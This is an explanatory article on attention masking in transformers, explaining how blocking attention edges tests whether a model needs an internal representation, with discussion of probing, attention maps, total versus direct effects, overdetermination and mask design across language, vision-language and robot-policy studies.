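# Attention masking as a test of whether a transformer needs an internal representation

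## Attention, internal representations and why correlation is not enough

Attention masking is a way to find out what a trained transformer relies on when it performs a task. The experimenter blocks chosen connections between positions in the input while the model runs, without changing the model's parameters, and measures how far performance falls. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the neural-network architecture behind most current language models, for machine translation. Researchers use masking, which many papers call attention knockout, to test claims about internal representations. A representation is a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that encodes some variable, such as the identity of a person named in the text or the place of a city on a map. Such a pattern is often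 easy to find, but showing that the model needs it requires an intervention such as masking.

### How a transformer moves information

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a numbered position. The model turns every token into a vector and then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2. Each position keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. If $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then, leaving aside a normalisation step,

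$$x_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attn}_i^l + \text{ffn}_i^l$$

where the two added terms come from the layer's attention block and its feed-forward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

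An attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their results. Each head computes three vectors at every position from the residual stream there: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For position $i$ it then computes

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that dimension. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the average back into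 the residual stream.

$M$ is the additive mask. In a model that generates text from left to right, $M_{ij}$ is 0 when $j$ is at or before $i$ and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues put this mask into their decoder so that each prediction could depend only on tokens already produced.

From here on, the query position $i$ reads the key position $j$ at layer $l$, with weight $a_{ij}$ and value vector $v_j$. A superscript for the layer or head appears only where it matters. An attention edge is the connection between the two positions at one layer, in one head or in all heads. Published papers often use "source" and "target" instead, but which is which varies between papers. Elhage and colleagues call the token that a head reads from the source, while *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive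 Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses "source" for the position that does the reading. When comparing two masking papers, it helps to check how each uses these terms first.

The test masks attention because every other operation in a standard transformer works on one position at a time. The feed-forward block and the normalisation step each apply the same function to every position separately. Information from token $j$ must therefore cross at least one attention edge to influence the prediction at a different position $i$. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It can at best learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", because it receives no information from earlier tokens. The argument does not apply to hybrid architectures whose recurrent or convolutional layers also mix positions, because information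 may still have another route at the same layer when an attention edge is masked.

Attention masking sets $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity before the softmax for chosen pairs of positions at chosen layers, so that position $i$ receives nothing directly from position $j$ at those layers. The model already has a mask, and this method extends it to more pairs of positions.

### What a probe shows

Most claims about representations begin with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from a model's activations. For example, a probe might predict each word's part of speech from the activations of a sentiment classifier. In the procedure Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher runs the trained model on labelled inputs, records the activations at some layer, trains the probe to map them to the labels, and scores the probe. Training the probe does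 not change the model.

A probe's high score means little without a comparison, because probes can decode a good deal even from networks with random parameters, and a flexible probe can memorise its training labels. To address memorisation, Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, proposed a control task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. A probe with 90% accuracy on real labels and 85% on random ones would be weak evidence about the model. In their experiments, linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity.

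Controls of this kind test whether the information is in the activations, but no refinement of the probe can show whether the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the probing procedure, in which researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, then score the probe without using the model's own predictions. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) similarly describes decodability as "a property of a reader".

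Suppose a model answers questions about which of two cities lies further north, and a probe recovers each city's latitude from the activations at its name. The model may compare the two latitudes, or it may have learned that Norwegian cities lie north of Italian ones and not use latitude. The probe's accuracy would be the same in both cases. A city's latitude correlates with its country, climate and language, and a vector that identifies the city will usually let a probe recover all of these. To tell the two cases apart, we have to change the model's internal state and see whether its answers change. The problem also occurs in practice. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property was of no use for the task and found that probes could still learn to predict it.

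### What an attention map shows

An attention map shows the weights $a_{ij}$ in one head, usually as a grid with darker cells for larger weights. It looks like a direct record of what information the model used. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and noted that many heads seemed to reflect the grammar and meaning of sentences.

In the formula above, position $j$ contributes $a_{ij}$ times a transformed vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. The map shows the weight but not the vector's length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT, a language model from Google that reads text in both directions. They ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the model and recorded the weights and the lengths of the weighted vectors. The separator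 token, which marks the boundary between two passages, drew large weights, as did full stops and commas, but the contributions of these tokens were generally small because their transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69 for the separator, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This result fits an earlier proposal by Clark and colleagues that a head puts its weight on the separator when it has nothing useful to collect, since the weights must sum to one.

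A token that receives little attention can also contribute a lot to the output. According to *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), such tokens in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than the rest. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Correcting for length, as Kobayashi and colleagues propose, gives a better picture of what a head collects, but it does not show that anything downstream depends on that information. Also, beyond the first layer, the vector at position $j$ no longer describes token $j$ alone, because earlier attention has mixed in information from other positions. A dark cell in the column for "Paris" therefore shows that the head read the residual stream at that position, but not which part of its contents mattered.

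### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated this at length in 2019, mostly about models simpler than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers and question-answering models that read a text with a bidirectional recurrent network and then applied one attention layer to the result. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should give a different prediction.

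Neither held reliably. The correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For a simpler encoder that did not mix information between words, it was between 0.48 and 0.84, which suggests that mixing causes much of the weak correlation. Jain and Wallace then searched for alternative weights, as different as possible from the originals, that left the prediction nearly unchanged, and frequently found them. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but a constructed set of weights that emphasized "was" produced effectively the same output. There were exceptions, such as when the model judged from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then did change the output, probably because a few words in such records are decisive.

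Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for each text separately, bypassing the trained component that computes them, so they had not shown that any model would produce the alternative weights. A second explanation also does not rule out the first if attention is only expected to provide one of several possible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter added a baseline missing from the earlier work by training models with attention fixed to equal weights everywhere. On a news-classification dataset, these models performed almost as well as those with learned attention (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.960 against 0.964), which makes the task poorly suited to testing what attention explains. They also trained whole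 models to attend differently and used the resulting weights in a simple word-by-word classifier, which scored 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.905 using the original weights. The learned weights therefore did carry information about which words mattered, at least on most of the datasets.

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "explanation", which experiments could not settle. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked a narrower question that has held up better. They set chosen attention weights to zero in a trained classifier, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. Rescaling kept the output from shrinking in a way that never occurred in training. Together, zeroing and rescaling change the weights just as setting mask entries to minus infinity would. Across four datasets, in 84 to 90% of test cases, neither removing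 the most heavily weighted item nor separately removing a random one changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suspected that the evidence was spread out. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Masking experiments have the same problem, because an answer can stay the same either when the masked information is irrelevant or when it is also available elsewhere.

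The figures from this dispute do not apply directly to language models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads in every layer. Researchers studying language models did adopt the practice of testing a claim about attention by altering the attention.

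### From removing heads to cutting edges

The first transformer units that researchers removed systematically were whole attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed one head at a time by multiplying its output by zero, then measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations. Of the 96 heads in the encoder of an English–French model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those improved the translations. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply after that. A head may be dispensable only because the remaining heads can do its work, so removing several heads together may do harm even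 if removing each one separately does not.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further and pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model for a loss of only 0.15 BLEU. Their method continued to train the encoder during pruning, so the surviving heads had a chance to take over lost functions. The number therefore tells us how few heads an adapted model can manage with, which is a different quantity from how many the original model was using. The heads that survived longest were those with recognisable jobs, such as reading the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. (A recent review, Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, reports the neighbouring-word heads as among the least important, which is the reverse of what the original paper found.)

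Removing a head is a blunt way to test a claim about a representation, because it deletes everything the head moves between all pairs of positions, while other heads in the same layer still attend to the position of interest. A claim such as "the model needs what it has stored at the city's name" concerns particular positions, so the matching intervention blocks attention to those positions in every head and leaves other attention in place. In 2023, Geva and colleagues used this method, which they named attention knockout, on factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct continuation by up to 60%.

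Masking is closely related to activation patching, in which the experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which inserting an activation computed on "Paris is in" at the same place while the model processes "Rome is in" may change the prediction from Italy to France. Unlike patching, which changes a state and leaves the connections open, masking closes a connection without changing the state at the key position at that layer.

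## What it means for a representation to be necessary

If a model needs a representation, its performance should fall when the experimenter masks the edges through which other positions read it. Let $P(\varnothing)$ be the performance of the intact model on a set of inputs, and $P(E)$ its performance on the same inputs with a set of attention edges $E$ masked. The effect of the mask is

$$\Delta(E) = P(\varnothing) - P(E)$$

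Suppose a model picks the more northerly of two cities in 90% of cases, but in only 60% when a mask stops the last position from attending to the city names. Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points, out of a possible 40 or so, since guessing would still give 50%. The edges in $E$ are necessary to the extent that $\Delta(E)$, the drop in performance from masking them, is positive. The result applies only to the trained model, inputs, performance measure and replacement for the masked attention used in the test.

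### What the effect depends on

The result of a masking test depends on the inputs, because they determine which information the model has to retrieve. If a prompt contains several worked examples that all ask for the northern city, masking the word "north" in the final question may change nothing, since the examples already show which city to give. If half of the questions ask for the southern city, the same mask on the same model could reduce accuracy to chance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the results of a patching experiment apply only to the prompts used in it.

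The same drop in average accuracy can also come from different changes to individual answers. If correct answers fall from 90 to 80 in a hundred, masking may have made ten correct answers wrong, or made fifteen wrong and corrected five others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that necessity is a claim about a particular input, that the output for this input would have been different without the component. They consider such claims hard to verify in general. A trained network is a favourable case because the experimenter can run the same input with and without the mask, but they still have to say what else stays fixed. The probability of necessity, which Pearl describes in *Probabilities of causation*, is a suitable summary. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that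 both occurred. For masking, this is the share of the intact model's correct answers that become wrong. If fifteen of the ninety become wrong, the share is about 17%, although accuracy fell by only 10 points.

Masking can have an effect on one measure and none on another. Suppose a model picks the higher-scoring of two answers, and the margin (the correct answer's score minus the other's) is 4. Two routes through the network contribute 3 each to the margin, and everything else contributes −2. Masking one route reduces the margin from 4 to 1, but the model still picks the correct answer, so its accuracy doesn't change.

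Finally, removing something from a model's computation always means putting something else in its place, and the result can depend on the replacement. Masking a key shifts its attention weight to the remaining keys, while other methods substitute zeros or values from another input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so the model depended on a nearly constant signal, and the test provided no evidence that this signal had anything to do with the particular city.

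### Total and direct effects

When an experimenter changes one part of a network, later parts respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate two quantities accordingly. For a component $Z$ with intact value $z$ and altered value $z'$, and an output $Y$,

$$TE = Y(\text{do}(Z=z')) - Y(\text{do}(Z=z))$$

$$DE = Y(\text{do}(Z=z', M=m)) - Y(\text{do}(Z=z))$$

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand, and $m$ stands for the values that all the other components $M$ had in the intact run. The total effect $TE$ lets every later computation respond to the change. The direct effect $DE$ freezes the other components, so that only the straight path from $Z$ to the output remains. (Both formulas subtract the intact output from the altered one, so a drop in performance comes out negative here and positive in $\Delta$.)

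A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows how much the total and direct effects can differ. Let $y = x + f$, where $x$ equals the input $u$ and $f$ is a later component that outputs 0 as long as $x = u$ and outputs $u$ otherwise. In the intact run, $y = u$. If we set $x$ to 0, $f$ outputs $u$ and $y$ is still $u$, so the total effect is zero. If we also hold $f$ at 0, $y$ falls to 0 and the direct effect is $-u$. However, a large direct effect does not prove that $x$ is important. Suppose instead that $f$ always equals $-x$, so that it cancels $x$. Removing $x$ again has a total effect of zero and a direct effect of $-u$, but $x$ never contributed anything to the final output.

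Ordinary attention masking measures a total effect, because it changes what the query position collects at the masked layers, and all later layers then compute on the altered residual stream and may offset or amplify the change. If the query position is the last one, part of the change reaches the output directly through the residual stream. A change at an earlier position has no direct effect, because it must cross at least one more attention edge to reach the prediction. To measure a direct effect, the experimenter would record the outputs of the later components in the unmasked run and substitute them during the masked run.

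Masking attention edges measures the total effect of those edges. This can be much smaller than the total effect of the state at the key position, because other positions can still read that state, and so can the same query position at layers outside the mask.

### Necessary and sufficient

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In practice, researchers test sufficiency by disrupting the behaviour, for example by changing the input, and then restoring one component's original activation. Heimersheim and Nanda call the removal test noising and the restoration test denoising, and stress that neither result implies the other.

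Their invented example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. The head's output is necessary because without it the neuron receives only "Peace". Restoring that output in a run on two random words does not bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's activation brings "Prize" back even though both input words are wrong, because the restored value contains the result of every earlier step. A component that passes a restoration test may therefore depend on many others that the intact model also needs.

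Suppose information can reach the answer by two routes, A and B, each a set of attention edges. What we can infer from a mask depends on how the routes combine.

| How the routes combine | Mask one route | Mask both | Restore one route after masking both | Status of each route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either route is enough | No change | Performance collapses | Performance returns | Sufficient, not necessary |
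| AND: the model needs both | Performance collapses | Performance collapses | No recovery | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Additive: each contributes a share | Partial loss | Larger loss | Partial recovery | Contributes, and may be neither |

Masking can be used for both tests here. The run with both routes masked is the spoiled run, and restoring A in it is the same as masking only B. Four runs (intact, A masked, B masked, both masked) are therefore enough to fill in a row of the table.

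A fire that requires both a match and oxygen is a familiar AND case. Pearl (2019) points out in *Sufficient Causes* that the two are equally necessary, but people blame the match because oxygen is almost always present. Striking a match will therefore usually start a fire, whereas supplying oxygen usually will not. Similarly, whether a restored component is sufficient depends on what the spoiled run left in place. A lightly corrupted input leaves most other conditions intact, so many components look sufficient.

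### The firing squad

Pearl's standard example of the OR case is an execution. A court gives the order, a captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. If A had not fired, B still would have, and the prisoner would still have died. The same is true with A and B swapped, so each shot was sufficient but neither was necessary. The textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning* mentions this as one reason for using a firing squad, since each shooter can think that the prisoner would have died anyway.

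*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) compares two readings of "had A not fired". In the first, the captain still gave the signal and A disobeyed. In the second, A held fire because the captain gave no signal, so B would not have fired either and the prisoner would have lived. Masking corresponds to the first reading because it blocks an edge and leaves everything before that edge unchanged. Changing the input corresponds to the second and will often disable both routes at once. An experimenter can therefore find a large effect from changing the input and none from masking without having made a mistake.

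Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found the same structure inside single attention heads. In their simplified illustration, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. If we mask the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. If we mask both, the weight goes to the third position and the output falls to 0. If we instead deleted only the first weight without rescaling the rest, the output would drop to 0.5. This OR pattern comes from the softmax, so it can arise in any masking experiment in which two key positions hold similar information.

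Some invented accuracies show how to read the four runs. Suppose the intact model scores 90%, and the score is 88% with A masked, 87% with B masked and 30% with both masked. The separate effects are 2 and 3 points and the joint effect is 60. Yavuz measures the interaction between two components as

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

which here gives 60 − 2 − 3 = 55. An interaction of zero means that the effects add up, and a positive one that each route covers for the other. If masking either route alone had already brought the score down to 30%, the interaction would be 60 − 60 − 60 = −60, the sign of an AND. An experimenter who masked A and B only separately would have concluded that the model hardly needs either. The joint run corrects this and also answers the question about sufficiency, since restoring A takes the score from 30% to 87%.

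Two routes can show a positive interaction in accuracy without carrying the same information. In the earlier example with a margin of 4, masking either route alone lowers the margin by 3, to 1, and the answer stays correct. Masking both lowers it by 6, to −2, and the answer becomes wrong. Accuracy therefore follows a perfect OR, although the effects on the margin add. Computing the interaction for both accuracy and the margin distinguishes this case from one in which the routes carry the same information.

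Yavuz's second experiment suggests that this happens in real models. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a question whose answer was "Simba" often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Yet the effects on the margin were close to additive, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted strongly. Separate subsets that could each change the answer existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the intact margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was above 4. Yavuz chose that cut-off after looking at some of the data, so the pattern is only tentative evidence, but it is what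 additive contributions and a threshold would produce.

### The edge, the state and its content

Suppose that masking the edges from the last position to the name "Oslo" reduces accuracy on the northern-city task to chance. This shows that the model needs those edges on these inputs. It doesn't show that the model needs the state at "Oslo", because the mask also increased the attention weight on other keys, and the extra input from them may have caused the drop. It also doesn't show that the model needs a representation of latitude, because the mask removed access to everything at "Oslo", including the correlated country and language and the fact that the word is a city name.

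Researchers often move from one of these claims to the next without saying so. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, and found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

*EWAM* (2026), a robotics paper from Yinwang Intelligent Technology, takes several of these steps explicitly. Its policy, a model that turns an instruction and a camera image into robot movements, processes language, video, and action streams of tokens through 30 layers. The language stream also holds the current image, and the video stream holds the observed frame and the model's predictions of future frames. Action tokens can read all three streams, but tokens in the other two streams can read only their own. Video information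 can therefore reach the actions only when action tokens read it directly, because no token in the language stream can act as a relay position.

The trained policy succeeded 92.80% of the time on 50 simulated tasks. Masking all video keys for action queries in layers 10 to 19 reduced its success rate to 0.25%. The same mask gave a success rate of 91.98% in layers 0 to 9 and 65.82% in layers 20 to 29. In layers 10 to 19, the policy succeeded 3.55% of the time with only the predicted frames masked and 81.40% with only the observed frame masked, so nearly all of the dependence was on the predictions.

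The authors note that the collapse might occur only because the network needs some input from that pathway, whatever its content. They therefore left the edges open and changed the content. For each of five tasks, they recorded the keys and values of the predicted frames in layers 10 to 19 from one successful run, and inserted them at the start of five other runs with different layouts. All 25 runs had succeeded without the insertion, and 4 succeeded with it. Some of this loss could come from any mismatched input. Stronger evidence comes from a task in which the robot has to adjust a bottle with the left or right arm, depending on which way the bottle faces. With the inserted content, the robot began with the right arm in all five runs, as in the recorded run, although three of them required the left. This suggests that the content guides the choice of arm. Inserting a recording of a successful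 left-arm run would be a useful control, since a policy that defaults to the right arm whenever it is disturbed would give the same result.

### What the trained model needs and what the task needs

Masking shows what one trained model relies on, but the task may have other workable solutions. The same paper also reports models trained with restricted access from the start. A model with full access reached 83%, and one whose action tokens could never read video in layers 10 to 19 reached 78%. The restricted model evidently learned another way to do most of the tasks.

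The 78% and the 0.25% come from set-ups that differ in more than the timing of the restriction. The masked policy had first trained on a large collection of robot trajectories, whereas the separately trained models had no such pretraining, and the paper warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly. Relative to each set-up's own baseline, masking lowered the score by 92.55 points and training without access lowered it by 5. Part of that difference may be due to pretraining, which could have taught the policy to rely more on predicted frames. To find out how much, one could apply the same mask to the unpretrained model that scored 83%, and retrain a pretrained policy without the middle-layer access.

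The restricted model could still read video in the other 20 layers. Its 78% result therefore shows that a policy can work without reading video in the middle layers, but leaves open whether it needs video at all. The masked policy had access to the same 20 layers but could not use them, because it had learned to collect this information in the middle of the network. The masking result therefore supports the claim that this policy needs its middle-layer view of predicted frames, but gives little support to the claim that the tasks require one.

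### Overdetermined and pre-empted causes

Philosophers have long known about the firing squad problem. It arises for the counterfactual theory of causation, which goes back to David Hume and which David Lewis developed in 1973. Under this theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research adopted this theory without accounting for its known problems, and that these problems bias its findings in predictable ways.

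The counterfactual test can miss causes in cases of overdetermination. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by this test neither throw was a cause. The same problem arises in pre-emption, where Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so by the test her throw was not a cause. Mueller classes as pre-emption the case of backup attention heads, which take over a task when the heads that normally perform it are gone.

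Mueller writes that when an active component has a backup, simple ablation would find the active component and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly, as those measured in language models usually do. A complete backup would hide the active component as well, as in McGrath and colleagues' toy model. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) accordingly treats both overdetermination and pre-emption as cases where any test that removes one cause at a time fails. Masking can therefore miss an edge that the model uses but does not need. The edge may carry all the information in the intact run and still show no effect when masked, because a second route then carries the information instead.

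Mueller's other problem is that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder. An experimenter can make this mistake in a masking study by showing that a relay position's state depends on some earlier edge, showing separately that the answer depends on the relay position, and concluding that the answer depends on the edge. Mueller allows the inference where everything has to pass through one bottleneck, such as a whole residual vector. Otherwise the experimenter has to mask the edge and measure the answer.

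One reply is to both remove components (noising) and restore them (denoising), as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, since removal misses the members of an OR and restoration misses the members of an AND. Mueller agrees, and adds that experimenters should also try activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a search method that combines removal and restoration. They classified connections in GPT-2 small as OR if only restoration found them, as AND if only removal did, and as additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second additive connection clearly increased the damage. The connections in an OR nearly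 always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. However, the circuits found by the combined method reproduced the model's behaviour only about as well as those found by removal alone.

Another reply is to change the definition of a cause. Under Joseph Halpern's modified definition, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies to neural networks, the test is whether the outcome would change if the candidate cause changed while some other variables kept their actual values. This handles pre-emption well. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause and Billy's does not. The corresponding experiment in a transformer masks an edge while holding the backup components at their values from the unmasked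 run, which comes close to measuring a direct effect.

The definition is less helpful when causes are simultaneous, because the prisoner still dies if B's shot is held fixed and the other shot is removed. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) counts each of several arsonists as a cause of a fire that one match would have started, but versions of the definition disagree about such cases. *What caused what?* (2017) analyzes an overdetermined death in which Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts each contributing act as a cause, while the modified one counts only combinations of acts. By the same reasoning, the two riflemen's shots are a cause only as a pair under the modified definition. Under either definition, an experimenter would mask the two routes together.

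*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that overdetermination is everywhere in neural networks, biological and artificial, but argues that every science that uses interventions has to deal with it by developing suitable control conditions. On this view, overdetermination complicates particular experiments but is not an objection in principle to explaining models by their representations.

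Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that contributions in neural networks tend to add up, so each has some measurable effect. Edin and colleagues have since reported the softmax version in every language model they tested, so the concession no longer holds for attention. Mueller also argued that missing even a few redundant components matters, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then mostly miss those kinds. One such omission is enough to make a masking study's conclusion wrong if the study tests a single claim.

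Testing every combination of routes would remove the doubt, but the number of combinations doubles with each added route. Yavuz had 4,096 subsets to run for twelve neurons. Thirty layers, each masked or left open, would require more than a billion runs. A masking study needs far fewer if its hypothesis specifies the alternative routes in advance, since two routes take four runs and three take eight.

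## Building the mask

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model needs the information it has stored at the token positions of two city names. To build the mask, the researcher lists the attention edges to block, specifying the query positions, the key positions they can no longer attend to, and the heads and layers affected. The researcher also decides whether the mask applies while the model processes the prompt, while it generates the answer, or both.

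### Query and key positions

If the prompt is "Oslo, Rome. The city further north is" and the claim is that the last position reads the latitudes directly from the names, the mask covers the edges from "is" to the tokens of "Oslo" and "Rome". If the claim is that the model needs the states at the names by any route, the mask has to stop every later position from attending to them. Otherwise "north" can attend to "Oslo" and become a relay position for "is".

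It helps to write down what each mask tests. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of a model that chooses between options listed in its input, does this for ten masks. One blocks the edges from an option's marker to the option's name, to test whether the model reads the name at the marker's position. Another blocks the edges from the name to the option's description, to test whether the model binds the two together.

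Geva and colleagues kept the query position fixed at the end of the prompt and varied which keys they masked. One mask covered the subject's tokens. Another covered all the other tokens before the last position, and it lowered the probability of the correct continuation by 35 to 45%. They also blocked the last position from attending to itself. This does not erase that position's state, because the residual stream carries it forward without attention.

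### Heads

A claim about a position normally calls for a mask in every head, whereas masking a single head tests a claim about that head.

*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of single heads in vision-language models, which receive an image as a series of image tokens alongside the text. The aim is to find which heads bring image information to the word that the model is about to generate. The query position is always the one that predicts the word, and the keys are image tokens. For the word "sheep" in one caption, the method selected 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. Such a ranking helps in deciding where to look, but it cannot replace a mask in all heads, because the effects of single heads need not sum to their combined effect. *WISH* also measures each effect at the output of the head's own layer, so its score leaves out any compensation by later layers.

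### While the model reads the prompt or writes the answer

A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the keys and values it computes at every layer. For each new token, it then computes only that token's query, key and value, and uses the query to attend to the stored keys and values. Each position therefore acts as a query only in the pass that first processes it, so the choice of which query positions to mask determines when the mask acts.

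The stored vectors are the reason why timing matters. Leaving aside normalisation, the key and value of position $r$ at layer $l$ are

$$k_r^l = W_K\, x_r^{l-1}, \qquad v_r^l = W_V\, x_r^{l-1}$$

If "north" attends to "Oslo" at layer 5, its residual stream contains information from "Oslo" from then on, and its keys and values can carry that information from layer 6 upwards. A mask applied only from the answer onwards doesn't change these vectors, so the answer can still get information from "Oslo" by attending to "north", even though it can't attend to "Oslo" directly.

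In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) separated the two phases in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a 64-layer model. The model had to count the objects of one colour in a simple drawing. When it gave only the final answer, blocking attention from the question's positions to the image lowered accuracy if the mask began below about layer 44. Blocking it from the positions that produce the answer caused no observed loss. When the model first reasoned in writing, the same answer-side mask lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 percentage points. A researcher who tested only short answers with an answer-side mask might have concluded that the model did not need the image.

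In a follow-up task, Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of a written answer under two conditions. The question's positions could read the image in the first condition but not in the second. The researchers recomputed the states each time and blocked the image from the 65th token onwards. With text taken from answers written with full access, the mask lowered accuracy from 87 to 81% in the first condition and from 80 to 66% in the second. The visible text was identical, so the larger loss must come from differences in the stored states, although the experiment does not show which ones.

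In a more extreme example, *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA. It either blocked attention between image and text while the model processed its input, or later blocked the action tokens from reading the image or the text. The table gives success rates in per cent on two sets of simulated tasks, Goal and Spatial, with 200 attempts per cell.

| Masked edges | π0.5, Goal | π0.5, Spatial | OpenVLA, Goal | OpenVLA, Spatial |
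|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 98.5 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| Between image and text, during input | 11.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From actions to text, during generation | 96.5 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From actions to image, during generation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 |

On the Goal tasks, π0.5 did just as well when its action tokens could not attend to the text, but it nearly always failed when image and text could not exchange information beforehand. The simplest explanation is that the image positions already contained the instruction and the action tokens read it there. OpenVLA needed both the earlier exchange and direct access to the text during generation.

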